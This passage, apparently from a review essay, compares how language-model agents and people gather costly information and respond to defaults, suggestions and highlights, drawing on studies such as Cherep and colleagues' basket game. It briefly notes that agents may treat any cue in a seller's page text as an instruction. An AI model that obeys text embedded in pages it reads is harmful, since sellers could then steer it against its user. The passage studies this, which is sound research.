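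In one example, a diner goes out three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, the diner prefers doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The fuller model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café but gives in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. That probability rises if the observer starts out thinking random choices are less likely. In another example, a diner who takes a long way round may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing it is closed.

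When 120 people judged explanations for similar journeys, after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. The model's inferences about other people are therefore much like those people make. But a probability of 0.59 is not far above even odds, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify one set of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies to their method, because the researchers chose which biases the diner could have. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the approach to people who are still finding out what they like, but it also assumes that their estimates approach their true preferences over time.

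A language model that only has to imitate shoppers can copy their wants and mistakes without telling them apart. An agent needs to separate the two if it acts for a user or encounters a page laid out differently from those in the records. Language models may have an advantage here because they learn from text in which people explain their choices, regret them and excuse each other's errors. They may therefore have already learned many of the assumptions people share about wants and mistakes.

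Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, offer some support for this. They trained a small model on simulated feedback that favoured a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. With a fixed precision, the model's accuracy on test questions fell from 42% before training to about 2%. They then had another language model estimate how likely each judgement was to be biased, and lowered the precision for those more likely to be biased. With this change, accuracy rose to 68%. Compared with the fixed-precision model, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points on each of the 21 types of bias that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy. It barely improved on the four types that the judging model detected less than 55% of the time.

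The normative assumptions came from the judging model and 20 labelled examples per type of bias. The questions also had correct answers, as logic puzzles do, whereas there is no correct answer to whether a shopper should prefer a familiar brand.

### Costs that a reward leaves out

Outcome optimisation means training an agent to raise an outcome measure, however it does so. Suppose a developer trains an agent to buy a kettle, and the reward is the kettle's value to the user minus its price. Reading one more review would improve the choice by 5p on average and take a person two minutes. Someone who values their time at £12 an hour would lose 40p of time to gain 5p, so they should stop. The agent's reward doesn't count reading time, so it favours reading the review. If the agent's time is nearly free, the user may be glad of the extra reading, but the agent won't be searching as the user would.

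Sometimes two ways of searching pay exactly the same. Under expected utility theory, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* explain, any mixture of equally good options is optimal, so the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the route that people take. What it does instead depends on where it started. Developers often penalise a model during post-training for moving away from its starting behaviour. Pitis gives the form of the best solution to this penalised problem:

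new odds = starting odds × exp( β × difference in reward )

Here β is higher when the penalty is weaker. If two routes earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the model keeps its original odds between them.

Small differences in reward may not change a model's behavior much either. In the worked example with two baskets, the player who opened all four cells finished 3.5 points behind the one who made a single well-chosen look. Suppose a model starts out opening everything 80% of the time and making the single look 20% of the time, and each strategy counts as one option. After training, it still opens everything 74% of the time if β = 0.1 per point, but only 11% of the time if β = 1. The formula describes the ideal end point, and a real training run may finish somewhere else.

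The softmax rule can also give too much probability to an option that comes in many versions. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good. The rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability in total. Four particular cells can be opened in 24 different orders, but a single cell in only one, so a training method that counts each order as a separate option could favour long searches for the same reason.

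The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for what people find effortful. Ortega and colleagues describe several theories that include such penalties, based on time, memory or computation. The basket game already deducts points for each reveal, so a reward based on its payoff discourages unnecessary reveals. However, that reward doesn't account for the effort of multiplying and remembering. People score well below the best possible average, so an agent that learned to maximise its points could end up further from human behaviour.

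To account for that effort in the reward, a developer needs to know how large it is for people, which again means separating what they want from the mistakes they make. Language models have the advantage of starting with habits learned from human text. Training on payoff may leave those habits alone when they don't affect the reward, but it won't create them if they are missing.

### Small errors over many steps

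Learning from human demonstrations is also difficult because each step an agent takes affects what it sees next. A shopping agent that clicks on an unfamiliar advert may reach a page that none of the recorded shoppers opened, where it has no example to follow. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how such errors build up in imitation learning, which trains a system to predict a demonstrator's actions.

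Suppose that in the situations the demonstrator met, the imitator makes a wrong choice with probability e per step. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

imitator's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + T²e

With T = 10 and e = 0.02, the extra cost can be as high as 100 × 0.02 = 2. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected extra cost would be 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. T is squared because the imitator has T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can affect up to T steps.

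The table adds a middle case, in which the imitator has a 2% chance of leaving the demonstrator's path at each step and never returns to it.

| Steps | Each mistake spoils one step | Imitator never recovers | Upper limit, T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 57.5 | 200, which is above the maximum of 100 |

The limit applies however the imitator learned, whether from demonstrations in its prompt or through changes to its weights. Demonstrations in a prompt can cover very few of the possible states. The 12 human games that Cherep and colleagues put in the prompt contain at most a few hundred states, a tiny fraction of the number a full-size table allows.

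Interaction with the demonstrator during training improves the limit on extra cost. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the imitator acts, and the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. The error rate e is now measured in situations the imitator itself reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. The extra cost is then roughly uTe, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With T = 10 and e = 0.02, the extra cost is about 0.2 if u is 1, and 0.6 if u is 3. If one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u approaches T and the advantage disappears. A badly chosen look in the basket game loses 2 points, but an agent may be unable to reverse a purchase.

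Later theory is more favorable to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied training with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for language models. They proved that the model's shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to the task length T if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the model can represent one rule that covers every step. In their simplified tests on language generation, task length made little difference.

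Human choices may not meet either condition. People vary from one occasion to the next, and Foster and colleagues show that with such demonstrators, growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. A record of clicks also omits what a shopper remembered or noticed, so a model given only the clicks may be unable to represent the shopper's rule. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that in such cases errors can grow with the length of the sequence, and that in the worst case no efficient method is likely to do much better.

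Researchers who train language-model agents treat compounding errors as a practical problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the learner begin a task and a stronger model finish it, which produces examples of recovering from mistakes. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes the teacher's steps with the learner's and reports that this works better than plain imitation on software tasks for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

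Both methods need a teacher that can respond on demand, which is easy for another model but tedious for a person. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that step-by-step correction suits such agents poorly, because it often becomes clear only later whether an action was right. In human search, people may also be asked about situations they would never reach. For example, a shopper who would never open 150 product pages may not be able to say what they would do after opening them.

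### What experiments could check

If people's choices don't show what they want and what they choose by mistake, an agent that learned from one layout of options should match people's new choices in that layout but diverge from them when the layout changes. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent records of people accepting a default kettle, then making a different kettle the default. An agent that treats the records as evidence that people like the old kettle will keep buying it, while one that treats them as evidence of habit will switch to the new default. Records from both layouts should help an agent match people more than the same number of records from one layout.

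If the argument about costs missing from the reward is right, training on payoff alone can raise an agent's earnings while its KS distance from people stays large. Two models that start with different search habits should keep them wherever those habits earn about the same. Adding a charge for each reveal should shorten their searches. The argument would matter much less if agents trained only on payoff came to search like people, with a KS distance from them close to the distance between two halves of the human group.

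To test for compounding errors, an experimenter could start an agent from positions copied from human games. If the agent agrees with people there but drifts away when it plays from the beginning, and drifts further on larger tables, its errors are compounding. People's answers about positions the agent reached should then help more than the same number of decisions from ordinary human games. If the agent disagrees with people even in the copied positions, it never learned their rule.

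## Controlled experiment: people and language models in the same game of costly search

An agent's earnings show little about how it searched, so comparing its search with a person's requires a record of both. Cherep and colleagues recorded fourteen language models playing the basket game, in which players pay to open cells before choosing a basket. The models played the same kinds of tables that people had played in the 2023 study by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, and the researchers compared what the models opened, chose and earned with the human data. The study first appeared as a workshop paper, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2024). The version published in PNAS in June 2026 covers models that did not exist then, including GPT-5.

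### How the models played

Seven of the models came from OpenAI, four from Google and three from Anthropic. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were released in 2025. Several were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

The team turned the game into text, with a question mark in every closed cell. The model calls one function to reveal a cell and another to select a basket. In games with a default, it can also call a function to accept or decline the offer. The team tried several ways of writing the table and kept the one the models handled most reliably.

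For each model and each style of prompt, the team ran about 340 games to test defaults, 320 to test suggestions, 300 to test highlighting and 300 to test the free cells of the "optimal" nudges. They also ran control games without a nudge. The prizes, prices and table sizes followed the same pattern as in the human games, and each session included practice rounds. In total, the models read and wrote roughly two billion tokens (short pieces of text).

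The experiment used three styles of prompt. The first contained only the instructions, the second also asked the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and the third added 12 games played by people. These example games made some models search less extremely but did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges.

The team estimated how often each player followed a nudge, accounting for similarities between games in the same session, and corrected for the number of comparisons. They treated a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

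| Nudge | People followed it | Models that followed it more | Models not significantly different from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | Seven models, 94% to 100% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |
| Random suggestion at the start | 35% | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |
| Random suggestion after a choice | 25% | Many models, 42% to 77% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |
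| Highlighted row, when another row is worth more | 57% | Eight models, 83% to 100% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 |

### Accepting the default

In 51% of games without a default, people chose the basket that the experimenters' rule would have picked. Most models were close to this rate, although GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that basket only 34% of the time. When the game offered that basket as a default, the human rate rose to 88%. The rate rose to 100% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini; 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini; and 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

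The rule treats every prize as equally valuable, and players learn this when they receive the offer. A well-calibrated player would therefore check how much the prizes differ in value before answering. In the earlier example with two baskets, the best player would open the default's cell in the 25-point row and switch baskets if the cell held a 3, which would happen 31% of the time. A model that ends up with the default in every game cannot be following this strategy.

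However, the habit loses only about half a point per game in that example. These games also cannot show whether a model accepts because it trusts the stated rule or because it accepts whatever the game offers, since the rule never changes.

### Following random suggestions

Suggestions help to separate the two explanations because the game picks the suggested basket at random. The suggestion is therefore no evidence that the basket is good, and a well-calibrated player would judge the basket by the cell that the game opens for free. With five baskets, a randomly chosen one is the best 20% of the time.

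People accepted suggestions made at the start of the game 35% of the time. Eight models accepted them significantly more often: every OpenAI model except o3 and GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the two older Claude models. These eight include most of the models that accepted nearly every default, which suggests that trust in the stated rule was not the only reason for accepting defaults.

In other games the suggestion came late, after the player had made a provisional choice. The game then added an extra basket and recommended it. People switched 25% of the time, while many models switched between 42% and 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 Mini switched less often than people, at 13% and 7%, although o3 Mini had accepted early suggestions more often than people did.

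Cherep and colleagues treat a large gap between early and late acceptance as a sign of poor calibration, because the timing does not change what the basket is worth. This standard seems too strict, because timing does change what the player knows about the alternatives. Suppose the free cell raises the suggested basket's expected worth to 170 points. At the start, every other basket is expected to be worth 150, so the suggestion looks best. A player who has already searched and found a basket worth 185 should turn down the suggestion. Some fall in acceptance is therefore reasonable, and people's rate did fall. o3 Mini's rate fell much more, but its refusals may have been closer to good play than another model's 77% acceptance rate.

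### Looking in the highlighted row

In the highlighting games, one random row is cheaper to open, and the researchers recorded whether the player's first reveal came from that row. When the highlighted prize was also the most valuable one, people started there 94% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku.

When another prize was worth more, people started in the highlighted row 57% of the time. Eight models did so more often: GPT-4o (83%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (86%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (91%), o3 Mini (93%), GPT-5 Mini (95%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (97%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (98%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (100%).

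A row that takes fewer points to search can be the right place to start even if its prize isn't the most valuable. In the worked example, one look in a row improves the expected choice by as many points as that row's prize is worth. Each look in the highlighted row takes 2 fewer points, so a player should start there only if its prize is less than 2 points below the best one. With more baskets, a player may open several cells in the same row, so the savings add up and the prize can be further below the best. Even so, a randomly highlighted row's prize will often be too far below, and people's rate of 57% was probably too high.

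The two rates have to be read together, because a player that always starts in the highlighted row looks perfectly calibrated when that row is the best one. People started there 37 percentage points less often when another row was worth more. Gemini 1.5 Pro still started there in every such game.

### How many cells they opened

The researchers used the KS distance to compare how many cells people and models opened. The distances ranged from 0.27 to 0.98, and nearly all were significant. At 0.98, the two groups hardly overlap.

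With 300 independent games on each side, even a distance of about 0.11 would be statistically significant, so it is more informative to compare the distance with that between random halves of the human group. The researchers also checked that their conclusions did not depend on the test's assumption of continuous measurements, since the data are whole numbers of cells.

The models searched either too little or too much. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely opened anything, while GPT-4o Mini often opened entire rows or columns. Opening a full row on a table with five baskets costs 10 points at the usual price. Asking models to reason step by step had little effect on the distances.

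The KS distance does not account for which cells a player opened, so the team also mapped their positions in the table. GPT-4o Mini tended to open cells in blocks, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the leftmost columns or the diagonals. In this game, a cell's position does not indicate its contents, and the columns are baskets numbered arbitrarily, so a player loses nothing by choosing the leftmost basket first. But a player who works along a diagonal moves to a new prize with each look, and spends points on rows that matter little. This may be why Claude 3 Haiku so seldom began in the best row.

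### Whether better free information led to better choices

The games with free cells came closest to directly testing sensitivity to the value of information. Each started with six open cells, so the quantity of information stayed the same while its quality rose from random cells, to extreme cells, to cells chosen by the resource-rational model.

People earned more with each improvement, and so did ten of the models.

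| Player | Random cells | Extreme cells | Cells chosen by the model | Gain from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 167 | 168 | 173 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 152 | 159 | 170 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 | 169 | 174 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 165 | 168 | 171 | 6 |
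| o3 Mini | 168 | 174 | 180 | 12 |
| o3 | 170 | 174 | 178 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 168 | 172 | 178 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 | 8 |

GPT-4o Mini was the clearest exception. It earned between 130 and 138 points regardless of the quality of the free cells, less than the 150 a player would average by choosing a basket at random.

A bigger gain doesn't mean greater sensitivity to information. GPT-5 gained 8 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 18, but GPT-5 earned more in every version. GPT-5 had less to gain because it already earned 172 points with random cells, and the best possible average is about 184.

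The test also measures only part of what a searcher needs. A player who never opened a cell could still earn more as the free cells improved, by multiplying the visible numbers by the prizes' points and picking the best basket. Claude 3 Haiku gained 12 points, the same as people, yet in the highlighting games it almost never looked first in the most valuable row. So the ten models could use good information when the game supplied it, but some of them were poor at choosing what to look up.

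Because the free cells were selected to suit people, Cherep and colleagues also tried to choose better ones for the models. They fitted a model of each agent's search to its recorded games, trained a neural network to score possible sets of free cells, and adjusted the human-based selection using the agents' behaviour. For the stronger reasoning models, none of these methods clearly improved on the cells chosen for people. This is some evidence that those models use information as people do, although the recorded games may have contained too little information to find a better set.

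### Earnings

In the default experiment, people earned 161 points on average when there was no default. GPT-4o Mini earned 143 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 146, because one bought too much information and the other bought hardly any. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash earned 148 and 151. Nine models earned between 159 and 166, about as much as people, and GPT-5 earned significantly more than they did, at 167.

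When the game offered a default, people's average rose to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. Models that had been up to 18 points behind people had caught up in earnings.

Most of this improvement came from the experimenters, whose rule counts every prize in every basket. To do the same on a table with five prizes and five baskets, a player would have to spend 50 points opening every cell. A player who accepts the default benefits from that count without spending any points. A model that accepts at once and earns 177 points finishes 27 points above random play, while people in the control games finished only 11 points above it after subtracting what they spent on search. A player who accepts every offer can therefore earn more than one who searches sensibly, as long as whoever makes the offers has looked at the contents and wants the player to do well.

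In the suggestion games, people earned 171 points without suggestions, and nine models matched them: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. With random suggestions, people still earned 171 to 174, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 kept up. Most of the others earned between 137 and 166.

In the highlighting experiment, people earned 168 points without the discount and 175 with it. The weakest models earned between 131 and 150 without it and between 141 and 155 with it, so the discount helped them too, but they still scored far below people.

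### Gaps in process and gaps in earnings

The team used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, to compare gaps in earnings and in process between people and models on one scale. The process gap was the difference in either how strongly players responded to nudges or how they searched, and it was often larger than the earnings gap. For example, GPT-4o earned 163 points against people's 161 in the games without a default, but it accepted every default it was offered, while people declined about one in eight.

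Evaluators who look only at results can therefore mistake a model for a human-like decision-maker. Cherep and colleagues note that net earnings in this game play the same role as the reward scores developers usually report for agents.

Some of the pattern follows from how d is calculated. Earnings depend heavily on luck, because some tables contain a rich basket and others don't, and a larger spread makes d smaller for the same difference in averages. In the worked example, the player who opens one cell and the player who opens all four differ by 3.5 points on average, but each player's earnings vary from game to game with a standard deviation of about 44, so d is only 0.08. An evaluator could see the difference in search from a single game but would need roughly 2,500 games from each player to detect the earnings gap reliably, many more than the 300 to 340 that each model played here.

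This partly explains why measured process gaps are larger, and it strengthens the practical case for measuring process. Someone who tests an agent with a few hundred purchases will learn much more from the pages it opened than from the money it saved. But a large process gap doesn't necessarily cost much money.

### Reasoning effort and what it costs

In the main experiment, reasoning models used their provider's usual settings. The team then varied how much GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could reason before each step. Providers define reasoning levels differently. Claude's "low" setting allowed 1,024 tokens, the same as Gemini's "medium". Claude reasoned about as much at low as at medium.

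GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults at its minimal reasoning setting and fewer with more reasoning. At medium effort, all three models accepted the default less often than people did. GPT-5 accepted 64% of early suggestions at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, while people accepted 35%. It accepted 13% of late suggestions at both settings, while people accepted 25%. With more reasoning, the gap between early and late acceptance shrank to about the same size as people's.

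Every model always started in the highlighted row when that row was the best one. When another row was better, every model still started in the highlighted row more often than people did, but the difference was significant only for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro at medium. With more reasoning, GPT-5 followed poor highlights less often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them more often.

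Cherep and colleagues therefore describe the improvement from reasoning as inconsistent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) also reports mixed effects of reasoning in agents that operate a graphical interface. The agents chose a preselected option about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning, but reasoning made them more responsive to a nudge based on social influence.

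At low effort, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, so a game with a default, which takes between 1 and 12 steps, could use up to 6,000. These games cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. A default lets a person skip the search, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one was present, perhaps because it reasoned about whether to accept.

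The team estimates that an application making thousands of decisions a day could pay hundreds or thousands of dollars a month for this robustness. At 1,000 decisions a day, $900 a month comes to 3 cents per decision, which matters little to someone making a single purchase. The cost matters more to a firm that runs cheap agents in large numbers, and gives it a reason to choose the settings at which agents are easiest to steer.

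### What the comparison with people can support

The experiment compares each model, a single decision-maker, with a whole group of people, so a model could copy one ordinary person perfectly and still differ from the group. The team also ran the models at a low temperature where the provider allowed it, which makes a model's outputs vary little from run to run. If a third of people always opened two cells, a third always opened five and a third always opened eight, someone from the middle group would have a KS distance of 0.33 from the whole population, and someone from either of the other groups would have a distance of 0.67. The benchmark that compares two halves of the human group doesn't allow for this, because each half also contains a mixture of people. Comparing each person's games with everyone else's would be fairer to the models.

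The same caution applies to the nudges. An average acceptance rate of 88% could arise if 60% of people accept every default and the other 40% accept 70% of them. GPT-4o would then resemble most people in that respect, even though it differs from the average.

This objection has limits. Individual variety can account for moderate distances, but it seems unlikely to produce one of 0.98 unless the person was very unusual. It also doesn't explain why so many models, from three companies, depart from people in the same direction on defaults. And when many people use the same agent, a lack of variety is a problem. If a shop preselects a bad kettle, some customers will notice and decline it, but if all the customers send agents that run on the same model, every agent may accept it.

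Another difficulty is that the study counts any departure from human behaviour as divergence, including following a nudge less than people do. Cherep and colleagues chose human behaviour as a baseline for predictable sensitivity. That baseline suits simulations, but an agent spending a user's money is better compared with the response that the information justifies. People probably followed poor highlights too often, so an agent that resisted them more than people did would serve its user better. The payoff data show that following suggestions was associated with lower earnings for many models, but they cannot show that refusing a random late suggestion was a mistake.

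People and models also played under different conditions. People clicked cells on a screen and earned a little real money, while the models read the table as text and gained nothing from their points. Cherep and colleagues distinguish nudge sensitivity from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes, because the influence here comes from the task and not from a person's opinion. They allow that the two may overlap if models are too ready to treat any cue in their input as an instruction. In a text game, the offer of a basket and the user's instructions both arrive as text, so some of the hypersensitivity may come from models following what they take to be instructions. The experiment does not test this, but the hypersensitivity would be a practical concern either way, because an agent reading a shop's web page also receives the seller's words as text.

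The researchers say that the task is stylised and does not establish how large the effects will be in realistic settings, though they also report that nudge sensitivity carried over to an environment with real data. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, quotes Cherep as saying that the effect "might appear differently in real-world settings". The basket game states the cost of every look and the value of every prize, which a shop never does. This could make the models look worse than they would elsewhere, because ignoring a stated cost is a clear error. It could also make them look better, because they don't have to work out what matters to the user. Cherep also told Dolan that an attack on an agent can potentially be detected and removed, whereas nudges will always exist because any page must present its options somehow.

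The experiment gives only indirect evidence about outcome optimisation, and some of it points against the study's own conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 were the only models that accepted random suggestions about as often as people did and earned about as much. All four are strong reasoning models, which developers train partly by rewarding them for solving problems correctly. If that training made them respond to nudges more like people, optimising for results may go further towards human-like decisions than the study suggests. The experiment can't settle this, because these models are also newer and generally more capable, and reasoning during use had its own effect. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted nearly every default, despite having the same training as at medium effort.

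All fourteen models have since fallen behind the frontier, and the study did not test their successors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku produced many of the most extreme results, such as the 1% rate of starting in the best row and the earnings below random play. The finding about reasoning effort is the most likely to carry over to newer models, because it comes from the strongest models in the experiment and because providers still let users reduce reasoning to save money. The weaker models' results remain informative about agents that run on small, cheap models, which can be a sensible choice for minor tasks such as comparing kettles.

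## Controlled experiments: sampling evidence and asking questions

In the basket game, several language models could use good information when the game supplied it but chose badly when they had to look for it themselves. Every cell in the game contains an exact number, but outside the game a product review may be wrong and a shop assistant may misunderstand a question. In other experiments, players gather unreliable evidence or question a partner, and some of these experiments score what a player looks up separately from what the player concludes.

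### Expected information gain

Researchers often judge a question by its expected information gain, the amount by which its answer should reduce the asker's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

P(s) is the probability of possibility s, and the sum covers all the possibilities. Sixteen equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 4 bits, because halving the list four times leaves one. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

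EIG(q) = H before − E[ H after the answer to q ]

Suppose a yes/no question splits the 16 cases 8 to 8. Either answer leaves eight cases, which reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3, so the question yields 1 bit, the most any yes/no question can yield. If a question splits them 2 to 14, there is a one-in-eight chance that two cases remain (1 bit) and a seven-in-eight chance that 14 remain (about 3.81 bits). The average remaining uncertainty is about 3.46 bits, so the question yields about 0.54 bits.

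Unlike this measure, the value of information depends on what the asker will do with the answer, and it is zero when no answer would change the asker's choice. Suppose a shopper is considering a kettle that is equally likely to come from any of 16 production batches, two of them faulty. A sound kettle would leave the shopper £10 better off and a faulty one £30 worse off, so buying without asking is worth £5 on average. Asking whether the kettle comes from a faulty batch yields 0.54 bits and is worth £3.75, because the shopper can then avoid the faulty ones. If two warehouses each hold eight batches, including one faulty batch, asking which warehouse will send the kettle yields a full bit but is worth nothing, because the shopper would buy either way.

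### Separating sampling from inference

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the player sees four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so only the final answer counts. In each round the game blocks up to three buttons at random, so the player sometimes cannot press the one they prefer.

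Suppose a player presses button A and sees red. The probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the probability for each other button falls to about 21%. If one press remains, pressing A again raises the chance of a correct final answer to about 44%. Pressing B instead yields about 0.09 bits of information but leaves that chance at 37.5%, because A is still the best answer if B shows green, and A and B are equally likely if B shows red.

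Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best strategy exactly, by working backwards from the final answer. With these settings, the player should always press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. A player who does this and then reasons perfectly names the right button 67.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers then split each player's shortfall into two parts. Sampling loss is the gap between the best strategy's success rate and the rate an ideal reasoner would achieve using the player's own presses. Inference loss is the gap between that ideal reasoner's rate and the player's actual rate.

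Fifty people played in a one-hour live competition, and 46 of them completed all 100 games. Twenty-eight language models played a text version, with at least 1,400 games in each setting. Eight of the models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Player | Sampling loss (percentage points) | Inference loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
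| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 Mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 |

People named the right button about 61% of the time and GPT-5 at high effort about 60%. People chose nearly the best buttons to press and lost most of their points when they drew conclusions. GPT-5 chose worse buttons than people did but drew better conclusions. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was significant in every setting except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

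Across the eight models, extra reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since at high effort the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote more tokens per press (about 8,000 to 12,000) than for the final answer (about 2,000 to 5,000).

In one game, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort noted that button C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it counted every press, found that C had shown red on five of seven presses and A on three of four, and correctly answered A. Comparing shares of red works here, but it is not a sound rule, because a button that shows red on its only press has a higher share than one that shows red on nine of ten, despite much weaker evidence.

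Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour. It performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Learning to predict people's choices had not made it as good as people at finding evidence in this task.

The comparison with people has a weakness, because people's screens prevented them from pressing a blocked button, while models could waste a round by trying. When the researchers excluded games with invalid presses, reasoning still helped inference more than it helped sampling. That check doesn't show how much of the gap between models and people comes from wasted presses. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may sample better.

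### When every look also earns or loses points

The button task separates gathering evidence from using it, but in many decisions people do both at once, as when someone learns about a new brand of tea by drinking it. Li and colleagues, who found in a betting task that two models staked about 90% of their points regardless of the odds, also gave people and models two tests that combine gathering and using evidence.

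In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw 80 cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did and learned to do so faster.

C and D have the same long-run payoff, but C's penalties are smaller and more frequent. In the last ten rounds, people chose them about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred D, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C. Choosing one over the other does not change average earnings, so a score based on earnings could not be used to detect these preferences.

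In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one counts. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Four models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. Those four models' mistakes more often came from continuing to apply the old rule, while people's mistakes were more often random. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes followed the human pattern.

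After the experiment, the researchers told participants how well the models had done and asked about AI advice. Although participants had scored lower than the models, they showed little interest in AI advice and did not believe it would make their decisions better or more efficient. Li and colleagues interpret this as a form of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. The participants were students in Xi'an, with an average age of 19, who had just played a game for a small payment. They may have seen little point in letting a machine play it for them, and might feel differently about using AI to compare 200 kettles.

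### Asking questions in Battleship

People also gather evidence by asking each other questions. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the captain, has to find four ships, each two to five squares long, on an eight-by-eight grid. The other, the spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots, and decides at each turn whether to ask or shoot. Forty-two people played in pairs, swapping roles over six games, for a total of 126 games.

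The study first tested how well people and models answer questions. People answered 92.5% of 931 questions correctly. Fifteen language models ranged from 52.5%, close to guessing, to slightly above the human rate. The models' accuracy rose by 14.7 points on average when they reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to check the board. Some questions, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", depend on the earlier conversation. People did nearly as well on these as on simple questions, but GPT-4o fell from 73% to 60%.

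Three models then played as captain, with GPT-5 as the spotter. Because spotters sometimes make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, a question's expected information gain is then

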